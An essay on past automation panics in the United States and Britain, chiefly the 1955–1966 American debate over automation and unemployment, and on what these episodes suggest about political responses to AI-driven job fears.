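# What past automation panics predict about political responses to advanced AI

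## What is an automation panic, and which ones can we learn from?

An automation panic is a period in which many leaders and much of the press expect machines to cause mass unemployment soon. The United States had one in the 1930s and another from about 1955 to 1966. Two more followed, one in both Britain and the United States from around 1978 to 1985 and one from 2013 to 2019. In each, politicians, employers, union leaders or experts changed what they said about machines, and in some they also passed laws and set up institutions in response.

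The fear that machines will replace workers is much older than the computer. *What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) traces it back to Aristotle, who imagined that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. The American economist Sumner Slichter probably coined the phrase "technological unemployment" in a *New Republic* article of February 1928, and John Maynard Keynes made it famous with an essay in 1930.

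### Displacement, unemployment and demand

Keynes defined technological unemployment as the joblessness that follows when ways of saving labour are "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour", a passage that *More than programming?* (2023) reprints. By this definition, jobs lost to machines lead to technological unemployment only if we find new uses for labour too slowly to make up for them.

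Suppose a coal town employs 2,000 miners, and over two years a new cutting machine lets the company produce the same amount of coal with 300. The other 1,700 miners are displaced, which may be a catastrophe for the town as shops lose customers, house prices fall and young people leave. Over the same period, employers in the rest of the country add a million jobs, and the national unemployment rate falls. A reporter in the town and a statistician in the capital can both describe what they see honestly and still disagree about whether machines cause unemployment. *AI and the Economy* (2026) makes the same distinction for artificial intelligence, noting that technology often destroys specific jobs without permanently reducing the total demand for labour.

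Now suppose 900 of those miners are still looking for work three years later, because the vacancies are 400 miles away or require a nursing certificate. Economists call this structural unemployment, meaning joblessness that persists because workers' skills or locations do not match the available jobs.

In another version of the story, no machine reaches the pit, but households and firms across the country cut their spending, the steelworks orders less coal, and the company lays off the same 1,700 people. The town looks the same. Here the cause is a fall in aggregate demand, the total spending on an economy's goods and services, and the remedy is different too. Retraining does little for miners when nobody is hiring, but a tax cut or a public works programme might help.

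This is why the diagnosis has mattered in politics, and why people have fought over it. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) compares two American labour economists who disagreed about unemployment during the Depression. Ewan Clague wrote in 1935 that machines would keep displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. Edna Lonigan argued in 1939 that unemployment had little to do with machines and blamed a failure of the price system. Most later economists have attributed the Depression to finance and weak demand.

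Vague use of the term "technological unemployment" prolongs the debate about it. Küsters and Schneider read 133 articles that use the term in twelve leading economics journals and found that 85 did not define it. Without a definition, a study showing that weavers lost work after a loom arrived can be taken as proof of technological unemployment or as proof against it, depending on whether the reader is thinking of weavers or the whole country. Küsters and Schneider propose that writers always state the scale (one worker, one occupation, or the entire economy) and the duration. In those terms, leaders in an automation panic fear technological unemployment that affects the whole economy for years, while the coal town has the occupational kind.

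### Leaders, commitments and the word "panic"

The elites in an automation panic are the politicians, officials, union and business leaders, and prominent experts whose positions shape policy directly. The average newspaper reader is not one of them, but enough worried readers can influence them.

Leaders' words and their commitments are different kinds of evidence. At a press conference in 1962, President John F. Kennedy called keeping full employment while automation replaced men "the major domestic challenge". That was a position, which he could have dropped with little consequence. A commitment is a law, an agency, a programme, a contract or a public pledge that is supposed to bind later conduct. A statute that funds retraining qualifies, since a later legislature has to repeal it or cut its funding to end it. Pledges are the weakest commitments. In September 2019 Bill de Blasio, then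 seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, pledged to make companies obtain permits for automation that would displace workers, but the pledge lapsed when he left the race soon afterwards.

The commitments governments make during a panic are only part of what they do for displaced workers. *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (Vickers and Ziebarth 2019) distinguishes active responses, which governments design with a new technology in mind, from passive ones, which come from existing programmes. Its example of a passive response is American disability insurance. Though the programme was not created to deal with automation, its growth became one of the most important responses to the long decline of factory employment.

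"Panic" is a contested word because it implies both that the forecast was wrong and that sensible people should have known better. People who dislike such alarm have long used terms like it. In 1965 the Machinery and Allied Products Institute, a trade body with an interest in the sale of machines, published the economist George Terborgh's book *The Automation Hysteria*. Econlib's *AI Won't Kill Work, It Will Reinvent It* uses "artificial panic" to describe the 2025 headlines about AI and jobs.

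The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey disagrees. In *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he calls the anxieties of both the industrial revolution and the 2010s "entirely justified". *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (The American Interest, 2020) takes a middle position, arguing that the alarmists of the mid-twentieth century got far ahead of themselves but were still "at least partly right".

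The first accusation is much easier to support than the second. Machines did not cause mass unemployment, but computers did change which jobs existed, what skills they needed and what they paid. Serious economists had not ruled out the danger, either. Küsters and Schneider found surprising agreement in economics journals that technological change can cause unemployment. So "panic" works best as a label for a state of opinion that leaves open who was right.

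### The episodes

| Dates | Country | Feared technology | Unemployment at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1811–1816 | Britain | Textile machinery | No national figures exist |
| 1930s | United States | Factory machinery, tractors | Around 20% in 1938 |
| 1955–1966 | United States | Automatic machinery, computers | Reached 7% in the early 1960s |
| About 1978–1985 | Britain, United States | Microelectronics, computers, industrial robots | Just under 11% in the US in late 1982, close to 12% in Britain in 1984 |
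| 2013–2019 | Mainly United States | AI, robots, driverless vehicles | Just above 4% in the US in mid-2018 |

The 1938 figure comes from *People are worried that AI will take everyone's jobs* (2024) and the early-1960s figure from The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*. These figures show that the unemployment rate alone does not explain the timing of the panics well. Mokyr and colleagues observe that worries about technology have often surfaced when growth was flagging, and the 1930s and early 1980s fit that pattern. The 2010s fit less well, since American unemployment fell throughout the period. Even the alarm of the 1930s began before the slump. In 1927, during the boom, Labor Secretary James Davis was already asking whether automatic machinery would leave the country with "a state of chronic and increasing unemployment".

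The table includes British machine-breaking for a different reason. The Luddites, who smashed textile machinery from 1811 to 1816, had more mixed motives than their reputation for foolish resistance to progress suggests. According to Mokyr and colleagues, the rioters in Nottingham cared more about low wages and working practices than about mechanisation, and those in Lancashire attacked machines as a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Only the well-organised wool-croppers of Yorkshire clearly set out to slow mechanisation. Economy-wide technological unemployment did not follow.

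The losses were still real. Factories wiped out handloom weaving and frame knitting quite quickly after 1815, and most home-based workers' incomes fell while factory wages rose. According to Frey, national output per worker grew by 46% between 1770 and 1840, while real wages at the lower end stagnated or fell. A 40-year-old weaver had good reason to expect the machines to ruin him. Mokyr and colleagues point out that his children might become engineers or telegraph operators, but that didn't help him. This case is a useful comparison for the other four because it shows what politics looks like when the people raising the alarm are right about their own livelihoods.

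### How to tell that a panic is under way

Shiller (2019), in *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now*, treats job fears as epidemics of stories. A story spreads while people pass it on faster than they forget it, then fades, and may return later in a changed form. He traces this pattern by counting phrases in Google's scanned books, where "technological unemployment" becomes more common through the 1920s and 1930s and "automation" takes over in the 1960s.

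That change of vocabulary also weakens the method. Anyone who searched only for the older phrase would miss much of the 1960s. It is just as easy to include irrelevant articles. Shiller's chart of newspaper articles, which Business Insider reproduced, tracks "technological unemployment" alongside "artificial intelligence", and many articles about artificial intelligence have nothing to do with jobs.

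Academic journals provide a rough check on the table. The articles Küsters and Schneider collected cluster in the 1930s, taper off into the 1950s, rise a little in the 1960s and 1970s, and pick up again after 2010. This matches the table, except that the late 1970s and 1980s barely stand out. They also used software to score the tone of every sentence containing the phrase, on a scale from −1 to +1. The gloomiest decade was the 2000s, at −0.192, compared with −0.165 for the 1930s. Few people remember an automation panic in the 2000s, so the number of articles seems to date these episodes better than their tone does.

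Polls are the most misleading of these ways to detect a panic. In 1965, after a decade of official alarm, the pollster Louis Harris asked Americans whether they felt threatened by automation at work. Only 8% said yes, and more than three quarters said it would make no difference, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. This suggests that the automation panic of the 1960s was mostly among leaders and commentators, and that most workers did not share it, at least about their own jobs.

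People answer differently about themselves and about everyone else. In October 2017, the Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson 2017) reported that Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about automation. Later that month, Rugaber (2017) described an AP-NORC poll in which most Americans thought their own jobs, and those of the people they lived with, were safe for at least a decade. Wording can also affect the answers. *I Object, Your Honor* (2017), from ITIF, a Washington think tank, accused Pew of leading its respondents towards the fear it then reported. ITIF is friendly to technology, but its complaint is a fair general warning that a single poll proves little. Showing a trend requires asking the same question over many years.

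Even so, *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) cites a survey in which the average American put their chance of losing their job within five years at 22%, higher than during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

Official action is a sign of a panic that is harder to fake. Legislatures hold hearings, their members introduce bills, and governments commission inquiries. At a Senate hearing in 1963, John Snyder, the head of U.S. Industries, said that part of society might be permanently unemployed. In the late 1970s, according to Pessimists Archive, the British prime minister, James Callaghan, asked a think tank to study what the new technologies would do to employment. A law with a budget is a stronger sign than a hearing or a bill. A hearing takes a committee only an afternoon and a bill can die unread, but a law with a budget means that a majority took the threat seriously enough to spend money on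 it.

A reasonable test for an automation panic is that coverage rises, a senior official publicly names machines as a cause of joblessness, and an inquiry or a bill follows in response. Quotations alone are not enough, because a determined reader could probably find an alarmed one for any year since Ricardo. ITIF's *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future* collects alarms from 1927, 1950, 1962, 1963, 1964, 1983 and 1984 to show that people have always said such things.

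### What a handful of cases can predict

Four modern episodes are too few to give a probability that leaders will lose interest when the feared unemployment fails to appear. Even if leaders lost interest in all four, the true rate could still be only one half, since a fair coin lands heads four times in a row once in sixteen attempts. The episodes are also not independent, because all of them involve the United States and leaders in each later episode could look up how the previous alarm had ended.

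The sample is also biased in a subtler way, because people tend to call a forecast of mass unemployment a "panic" only after it has failed. A list of panics will therefore consist mostly of failed forecasts, which makes it poor evidence about whether AI will destroy jobs. It is better evidence about how governments behave when they believe machines are about to destroy jobs, because the governments in these cases held that belief whether or not the forecast came true.

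Even there, scale may limit the comparison. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, argue that good data from the wrong period produces bad forecasts. An economist in 1750 with modern statistical tools and excellent data on the recent past, they say, would still have failed to predict the industrial revolution. They suspect that its first phase, from about 1750 to 1850, may be the only real precedent for what technologists now promise. If so, the machine-breakers deserve more weight than the single row they have in the table.

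A few well-documented cases support more modest conclusions. One counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that governments always react in a certain way. Letters, speeches and committee records can show why a leader changed position, which a statistical correlation across hundreds of cases often cannot. If the same sequence of events occurs in different countries and decades for the same stated reasons, it is reasonable to expect it again unless the conditions those reasons depended on are different.

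Vickers and Ziebarth are even more cautious. They argue that technological breakthroughs are hard to foresee, so governments always end up improvising, and that history does not provide a list of recommended policies. That is a good argument against predicting which bill will pass, but a weaker one against predicting what happens to a programme after the emergency that justified it fails to arrive. By then the improvising is over, and the programme has a budget, a staff and people who depend on it.

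## How did American leaders change their minds about automation between 1955 and 1966?

Congress held its first hearings on automation in October 1955, when jobs were plentiful, and no witness wanted to stop it. Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, chaired nine days of testimony from more than twenty witnesses. They included Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, one of the country's two big union federations; John Diebold, the consultant who gave "automation" its modern meaning; and John Snyder of U.S. Industries, who eight years later warned senators about permanent unemployment.

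Patman's subcommittee worried most about a shortage of skilled people. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955) reported that almost every witness had warned of too few scientists, technicians and skilled workers. Subcommittee members had also heard that the Soviet Union was turning out engineers at nearly twice the American rate. Their eleven recommendations began with keeping the economy prosperous, so that anyone who lost a job to a machine could find another. They saw no need for a broad new economic law, since the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to pursuing high employment. They also asked for more education, better statistics, a stronger federal employment service and help for towns with persistent unemployment. They thought employers should pay for retraining out of the money the machines saved.

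Union and business witnesses disagreed fairly mildly about the working week. Most of the industrialists expected people to want more goods rather than more free time, while the union leaders expected hours to keep falling. The subcommittee was happy for Americans to choose shorter hours as a reward for higher output, but it rejected cutting the week to share out a shrinking amount of work.

The subcommittee's calm depended on high employment, and its members noted that a serious recession could make adjustment much more painful. More than 750,000 people were joining the labour force each year, and if automation proved to be reducing their chances of a job, the subcommittee would have to reconsider. Its members also admitted that they had passed over differences of emphasis to present as much agreement as possible, so the witnesses may have been less united than they appear.

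Frazier's *Lessons From 1955* (2025) treats the eleven recommendations as a blueprint for governing AI. They are coherent, but Patman's subcommittee wrote them for an economy that was already meeting the first and most important one, and the policy did not last unchanged through the next bad recession. Within six years a president was asking Congress to pay for retraining that the subcommittee had left mainly to employers.

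### Kennedy, the recession and retraining

Unemployment was 5.0% in June 1959. A recession began in April 1960 and ended in February 1961, and by May 1961 the rate had reached 7.1%, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist.

John F. Kennedy was running for president when the recession began. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention* (Kennedy, 1960), he told union delegates in Michigan that automation promised prosperity but also carried "the dark menace of industrial dislocation". He described miners in West Virginia who had lost their jobs to machines and could not feed their children. He made seven proposals, including one to let displaced workers keep their unemployment benefits while they took training courses. Under existing law, they could lose those benefits because they no longer counted as available for work. He also wanted the federal government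 to spend much more on retraining and to tell displaced workers about vacancies across the country.

His seventh proposal was faster economic growth, and he said that without it the other six could not stop unemployment from rising. He blamed slow growth on the previous eight years of policy under Eisenhower, whose Republican administration he was campaigning to replace. So even his most alarming speech about automation was partly a criticism of Eisenhower's economic record.

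In February 1961 *Time* reported that many labour experts put much of the blame for the country's 5.4 million unemployed on automation, but acknowledged that nobody had yet separated the jobs lost to machines from those lost to the slump.

On 25 May 1961, in the speech that proposed the moon landing, Kennedy also asked Congress to train or retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years. He said automation and industrial change had made their skills obsolete. This was a real but small change in what Washington was prepared to fund. Even half a million places over four years would have covered less than a tenth of the people who were out of work that February.

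In January 1962 a committee of union leaders, executives and public figures gave President Kennedy a report on automation. In *Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation*, Kennedy (1962) called the problem "as important as any we face". A month later, when unemployment had fallen from its peak but was still at least 5.5%, a reporter told him that the Labor Department estimated machines were replacing about 1.8 million jobholders a year, and asked how urgent the problem was.

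Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference*, answered that a growing economy could absorb the 1.8 million displaced workers, apart from special trouble in industries such as steel and coal. A sentence or two later he said it could absorb "a good many" of them. He then called maintaining full employment during automation the major domestic challenge of the sixties. Quoting only that last line makes him sound more fearful of machines than he was.

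His numbers were shaky too. He said the country needed 25,000 new jobs a week for displaced workers and new entrants to the labour market combined. That comes to 1.3 million a year, fewer than the 1.8 million displaced workers alone. Officials may have assumed that many of the displaced would move into existing jobs. None of the reporters pressed him on the figures.

### What unions and employers wanted

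The January 1962 report shows where unions and business stood, because its writers had to sign it or explain why they would not. Kennedy had appointed seven union leaders, seven business executives and five members of the public, and two cabinet secretaries took turns as chairman. The Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) reprints the report with every footnote and dissent.

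The committee agreed unanimously that automation was essential to national welfare and defence. Its members went well beyond Patman's group, though, in wanting public subsistence payments for people in retraining, public money to help unemployed workers move to where there were jobs, a list of public works ready to start at short notice, and possibly tax cuts if joblessness stayed intolerable. They said they could not tell how much of the unemployment came from machines.

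The unions disagreed with the text mainly over working hours. The committee had written that shortening the working week mattered less for now than reaching full employment. Five union leaders, including Reuther and George Meany, president of the merged AFL-CIO, added a footnote warning that the country would have to shorten working time through bargaining and by law if unemployment did not fall substantially soon. Reuther and two others added a second footnote urging faster movement toward shorter hours if full employment did not arrive.

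This looks like a change of mind for Reuther. The American Interest describes him as having been lukewarm about the AFL-CIO's campaign for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay, because he doubted that Americans would use the extra leisure well. He had preferred to bargain for a guaranteed annual wage, which would weaken an employer's incentive to replace workers with machines. But he may not have changed his mind much, and may simply have thought the threat of shorter hours was useful in bargaining.

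Other union officials were blunter. In 1963, *Life* magazine printed a picture of a new machine tool surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. According to the Wilson Quarterly, a union official at a plant with one of these tools told *Life* that 60% of his members would lose their jobs without a shorter work week.

Still, the unions wanted a share of what the machines produced, and hardly any asked to hold the machines back. In 1964 the AFL-CIO complained that the government had spent billions encouraging automation through tax write-offs and research subsidies while doing little for the workers it displaced. It proposed a national commission with subpoena powers and a clearinghouse to give early warning of technological change. One affiliate, the Office Employes International Union, went further and wanted the commission to regulate the introduction of equipment that displaced workers,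 much as the government already regulated the sale of securities. But even its secretary-treasurer opened his letter by saying that the union did not oppose automation.

Business leaders disagreed about automation. Snyder, who made automatic machinery, was among the most worried people in the debate, while Diebold, who advised companies on installing it, was among the calmest. Diebold accepted that some people would lose their jobs to automation, but he doubted that computers would spread quickly through the economy and complained that critics relied on anecdotes. He thought education would reduce the harm, and that learning to think would matter more than specialised technical knowledge.

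Thomas Watson Jr., whose company IBM sold the computers, signed the 1962 report without a separate comment. Henry Ford II refused to sign. He pointed out that productivity had recently been growing more slowly than the post-war average, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden acceleration in technology. He thought the real danger was wages rising faster than productivity, and he called a compulsory shorter week "a confession of defeat". His company negotiated with Reuther's car workers, so he had an interest in blaming wages, but his point about productivity was strong.

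The other dissenter was the economist Arthur Burns. He knew of no evidence that technology was a major cause of the recent unemployment, and he objected to feeding what he thought were exaggerated fears. He also worried that generous benefits, introduced all at once, might tempt some people to take longer to find work and so leave unemployment permanently higher.

In 1964 the Chamber of Commerce supported a proposed commission on automation but asked Congress to remove "automation" from its name, because union officials were calling automation "the curse of the country". Congress kept the word but put "Technology" before it.

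### The Triple Revolution

Some intellectuals were alarmed before the politicians were. In 1950, five years before Patman's hearings, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared the automatic machine to slave labour and predicted unemployment that would make the Depression look like "a pleasant joke". Others never accepted this, including the sociologist Daniel Bell, who in 1956 called the popular picture of unattended factories and a jobless population silly. Still others, such as the sociologist David Riesman, worried that Americans would have so much spare time that they would need a federal Office of Recreation.

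The boldest statement came on 22 March 1964, when unemployment was around 5.5% and falling. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about three upheavals, in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", meaning automation directed by computers. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, the memorandum was drafted by W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science writer Gerard Piel and the economist Robert Theobald. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, two founding figures of the student left, and Bayard Rustin, who had organised the 1963 March on Washington.

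The signatories reasoned that most people in an industrial economy earn the right to consume by holding a job, but cybernated machines could produce almost without limit and needed fewer and fewer workers. People without work could buy little, so goods the country could easily make went unmade, and other workers lost their jobs in turn. Most economists thought the government could break this circle by raising demand. The signatories disagreed because they expected private employers to create hardly any new jobs outside services, and eventually few even there.

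They concluded that the country should stop relying on jobs to distribute income. They asked for an unqualified commitment to give every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right". For the transition, they proposed a more familiar programme of teacher training, public works, low-cost housing and public transport.

The signatories' evidence was mixed. Productivity had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than its historical average, and they expected it to speed up further. But the economy was recovering from a recession in those years, and output per worker often jumps in a recovery because firms put idle staff and plant back to work. Their evidence of hidden unemployment was stronger. The official count was about four million, but they estimated that over eight million people wanted work, including those who had given up looking. They argued that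 a falling unemployment rate should therefore not reassure anyone, which also made their forecast harder to disprove.

The argument dealt with civil rights throughout. The signatories reported unemployment of about 30% among Black teenagers, against about 15% for all teenagers, and wrote that Black unemployment rates were regularly more than double those of whites. The civil rights movement was demanding jobs, but the signatories called promises of jobs "a cruel and dangerous hoax" because, they argued, jobs were disappearing even for white workers who had always had them. Rustin signed this statement only seven months after a march for jobs and freedom.

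"The Triple Revolution" contradicted itself on the speed of change. In one passage it criticised unnamed authorities who wanted to slow technology down, and said society should encourage cybernation. Several pages later, point nine of its transitional programme proposed using the government's licensing power "to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation". The text had more than thirty signatories, so it probably had to include more than one opinion. Theobald and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker, added their own footnote saying that machines would take most of the new conventional jobs anyway and that the transitional programme suited the old economy better than the coming one.

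A few months later Theobald (1964), in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, insisted that the change was completely new, not a continuation of the previous 150 years. Patman's subcommittee had said nearly the same in 1955, when it warned against treating automation as "more of the same". But the subcommittee was calm about the technology, while Theobald demanded that the economy be rebuilt.

Lee White, one of Johnson's lawyers, replied for the White House on 6 April. He thanked the committee, listed the president's poverty legislation and request for a commission on technology, and promised "thoughtful consideration", but did not mention a guaranteed income.

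### The reversal of 1965 and 1966

Johnson got his commission in August 1964, when unemployment had fallen to about 5.0%. Public Law 88-444 required the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress (1966) to assess technological change and recommend what federal, state and local governments should do about it. Unemployment was down to 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966.

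Meanwhile, intellectuals had begun to disagree publicly about automation. Robert Heilbroner, an economist who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, argued in the first issue of *The Public Interest* in 1965 that machines were threatening clerical skills such as sorting, filing and checking, and would gradually make human labour redundant. In 1966 he reviewed a book by Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate who expected average family incomes to keep rising for decades. Heilbroner could not believe that people would find ways to spend so much, unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". Simon replied that he trusted people to manage it "without vomiting". He also wrote that fear of automation was distracting people from population, poverty and nuclear weapons, which deserved their worry more.

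Simon was right about people's appetite for goods, but like nearly everyone, he failed to foresee that middle-class earnings would stagnate.

The commission rejected the claim that the United States was on the verge of a complete economic transformation, writing, "We dissent from this view." It examined the 36 largest industries and found 16 in which automation was unlikely to arrive within ten years. It said that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and attributed the high unemployment since the Korean War mainly to demand that had failed to keep pace with productivity and a growing labour force.

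The change by 1966 was partly in which experts the government listened to. Bell, who sat on the commission, had thought the forecasts silly ten years earlier, and Burns and Ford had rejected the automation diagnosis in 1962. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes the Johnson administration turning to economists for authoritative guidance during an "automation panic" and getting advice that was contested and sometimes contradictory. The earlier turn towards alarm had also involved new people in office as much as people changing their minds. Eisenhower's labour secretary, James Mitchell, praised Patman's hearings in 1955. By 1964 Kennedy's appointee Willard Wirtz held the job and was talking about a "human slag heap".

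Falling unemployment made the commission's conclusion easier to reach, and its members might have written more cautiously if the rate had been 7%. They could fairly reply that the fall was evidence for their conclusion. If machines had been the main cause of unemployment, higher public spending and lower taxes should not have reduced it so quickly while automation continued.

### What moved and what did not

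Ideas about income and public employment changed most. In 1955 Patman's group proposed nothing like a guaranteed income. In 1962 Kennedy's committee wanted longer and better unemployment benefits, and public support for people in retraining. Two years later a group of outsiders, mostly on the left, asked for income as a right. In 1966 a presidential commission recommended a minimum family income and proposed that the government become employer of last resort, providing useful public jobs for people no one else would hire.

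The commission rejected the forecast behind the Triple Revolution memorandum but accepted a weaker version of its main proposal. Theobald and his allies wanted an income for everybody because they thought paid work was ending. The commission expected most people to go on working and wanted a minimum income for families who could not provide for themselves. It could therefore justify the proposal by poverty alone, without predicting that automation would end paid work.

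Leaders also changed their minds about retraining. At first they thought employers should pay for it, but they came to expect taxpayers to fund most of it. The idea of a shorter working week lost ground, because the unions' threat to push for it depended on high unemployment, and unemployment had fallen by 1966.

Almost nobody with power proposed slowing automation in these years. The exceptions were the licensing idea in the Triple Revolution memorandum and the request from the office workers' union, and neither came from government. Rivalry with other countries was a major reason. Patman's witnesses pointed to Soviet engineers, and the 1962 committee tied automation to "freedom's fight for survival". In 1964 the commerce secretary, Luther Hodges, told senators that foreign competitors were catching up and suggested that some firms were losing jobs because they had failed to modernise. He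 said value added per worker in the car industry ranged from $6,680 in the weakest plants to $23,470 in the best.

The government was also a large customer. It planned to spend $165 million on computers in the 1965 fiscal year.

Official thinking about the basic remedy did not change much. Patman's subcommittee, Kennedy, his advisory committee and the 1966 commission all put economic growth first. Alarm about automation led to additional programmes for people whom growth might not help.

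### Did automation move them, or did unemployment?

Unemployment seems to have determined when leaders were alarmed, while automation had more influence on what they asked for. Timing is the best evidence for the first claim. Leaders were calm when jobs were plentiful in 1955, asked for retraining money when unemployment passed 7%, and lost interest as it fell below 4%. The number of computers, however, was still growing when the alarm faded. About 18,000 general-purpose computers were at work in 1964, thirteen years after the first commercial one. Senator Jacob Javits's 1963 resolution for a commission explicitly linked displacement to unemployment, calling it a major problem "particularly in view of the current level of general unemployment".

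The Triple Revolution memorandum made the most radical demands, but it came nearly three years after unemployment peaked in 1961, so joblessness alone was not driving opinion. By 1964 the civil rights movement had put Black unemployment at the centre of politics and Johnson had declared war on poverty. The signatories used both to argue that the ordinary job market had failed.

Wirtz's testimony in July 1964 shows how easily leaders could confuse the effects of automation with other social problems. He told the Senate that the country was throwing away 250,000 to 300,000 boys and girls a year because it had not adjusted to technology. Moments later he explained that he had projected the figure from rates of juvenile delinquency and school dropout. He went on to discuss drug addiction and families that had been on welfare for generations. Machines may well have removed some of the unskilled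 work those teenagers would once have found, but his figure did not measure jobs lost to machines.

Federal estimates of displacement were much smaller. At a senator's request, the Budget Bureau asked federal agencies how many employees computers would displace in the 1965 fiscal year. The agencies, which employed about 2.25 million people, reported 4,141, and the bureau's director expected nearly all of the displaced employees to move to other jobs. The Defense Department expected computers to displace 2,050 of its staff in a year when it planned to reduce its staff by 17,080.

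Automation was a convenient excuse, but it also gave leaders a reason to pay for retraining and cut taxes. Anyone who believed that machines would soon produce almost unlimited wealth could argue that the country could afford an income for all. Automation also gave people who agreed on little else something to support together. By the summer of 1964, the AFL-CIO and the Chamber of Commerce were both asking Congress for the same commission, though they disagreed about its name.

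## Why did mass unemployment not arrive, and who lost work anyway?

The 1966 commission blamed weak demand for a decade of high unemployment, taking one side in an argument economists had been having since at least 1961. That year William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, called for programmes, such as retraining, to address "the who, the where and the why of unemployment". He warned that trying to cure structural unemployment by raising total spending would cause inflation. Walter Heller, the chairman of Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, and his two colleagues replied that structural unemployment was relatively unimportant and that the real trouble was "inadequate demand", according to TIME's *The Economy*.

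Economists on Heller's side, often called expansionists, blamed fiscal drag. As incomes rise in a recovery, a progressive tax system takes a growing share of them. If the government does not spend the extra revenue, the tax system drains spending from the economy and the recovery stalls before everyone has a job. Heller's council therefore wanted a large tax cut, first of $10 billion and later of $13 billion. Robert Solow, who later sat on the commission, agreed with Heller about machines. In a July 1962 essay, reprinted as *52 Years Ago* (Solow 2014), he listed automation among the problems that did not worry him, though he thought it economically important.

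Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University, argued the structuralist case to the Senate in 1963 and defended it again in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (Killingsworth 1979). He thought postwar economic change had "twisted" the demand for labour. Farm work was collapsing while education, health care and research were growing, so employers wanted fewer poorly educated workers and more well-educated ones. Most people adapted, but a growing number lagged behind. His evidence was that unemployment had risen among the less educated while falling among the better educated.

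The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Killingsworth accepted that the fiscal drag argument had some merit. Heller's council supported retraining, but expected little from it until demand recovered, and was content with a training budget of about $130 million, a hundredth of the tax cut. They disagreed mainly about how far extra spending could lower unemployment. In October 1963, with the rate at 5.6%, Heller told senators that the tax cut alone would bring it to 4%. Killingsworth expected employers to run short of skilled workers, and prices to rise, before it got that low.

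Neither man predicted the end of work. Killingsworth's definition of structural unemployment also included jobs lost when industries moved away or customers' tastes changed, so he could have been entirely right even if machines were not the main cause.

The council thought it had a statistical refutation. In 1961 the staff of a congressional committee used the pattern of 1948 to 1957 to predict unemployment among blue-collar workers and in goods-producing industries. Most of the groups thought vulnerable to technology turned out to have lower unemployment than predicted. Killingsworth objected that the staff had tested a theory nobody held, one that assumed a sudden upsurge in structural change from mid-1957 and adequate demand throughout. He was right about that, and he also distrusted the occupational categories. Still, the result weakened the case for blaming factory automation in particular.

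### The commission's arithmetic

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress approached the question through bookkeeping. If workers produce 3% more per hour this year and customers buy only 3% more, employers need no extra hours of work, and there is nothing for new members of the labour force to do. Shorter hours help, because they spread the same work over more people. So unemployment falls only when output grows faster than this:

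**productivity growth + labour force growth − fall in average hours**

The commissioners put the post-war trend in productivity growth at 2.8% a year, counting government employees. The labour force grew by 1.5% a year between 1953 and 1960, and working hours had long been falling by 0.3 to 0.4% a year. At those rates, output had to grow by about 4% a year to keep unemployment steady, but it grew by only 2.4%.

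A gap of 1.6 points a year for seven years should have added about eleven points to the unemployment rate, but the rate rose only from 2.9% in 1953 to 5.6% in 1960. The commissioners also wrote that 0.4 points more growth a year would have prevented any rise, which seems impossible if the gap was 1.6 points.

They explained the difference in a footnote, where they assumed productivity growth "no higher than that actually recorded". Recorded growth was well below trend. Unemployment rose by about 0.4 points a year, and hours fell by about 0.6% a year according to the commission's table, so output per hour can have grown by only about 1.9% a year.

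| Per cent a year, 1953–60 | With trend values | Worked back from what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 2.8 | about 1.9 |
| Plus labour force growth | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minus fall in hours | 0.3–0.4 | about 0.6 |
| Output growth needed to hold unemployment steady | 3.9–4.0 | about 2.8 |
| Actual output growth | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Shortfall | 1.5–1.6 | about 0.4 |

Weak demand probably explains much of the slow productivity growth, since firms with poor sales leave staff and machines partly idle. They also cut workers' hours, which may be why hours fell faster than usual. If customers had spent more, productivity would have grown faster and the economy would have needed more than 0.4 points of extra growth, so the true shortfall was between 0.4 and 1.6 points. The commissioners acknowledged that productivity, hours, the labour force and output all affect one another. They also wrote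 that productivity had been rising "more rapidly than usual" in the late 1950s, which is hard to reconcile with their own calculations unless "usual" meant before the war.

After 1960, output grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. Had the trend values held, unemployment would have fallen by about three points instead of one and a half. If the labour force was still growing by about 1.5% a year, productivity must have been growing by about 3%.

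Output per hour grew slowly while unemployment was rising and quickly while it was falling. If machines had been the main cause of unemployment, the reverse should have happened. This is the best evidence against that explanation, and Henry Ford II made part of the point in his 1962 dissent.

The commissioners did find that technological change was speeding up. Output per hour in the private economy rose by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Walter Reuther and four other members thought this increase of more than half deserved a more urgent report. Without farming, the rate rose only from 2% to 2.5%. Much of the acceleration was in agriculture, while the public argument was about computers and factories.

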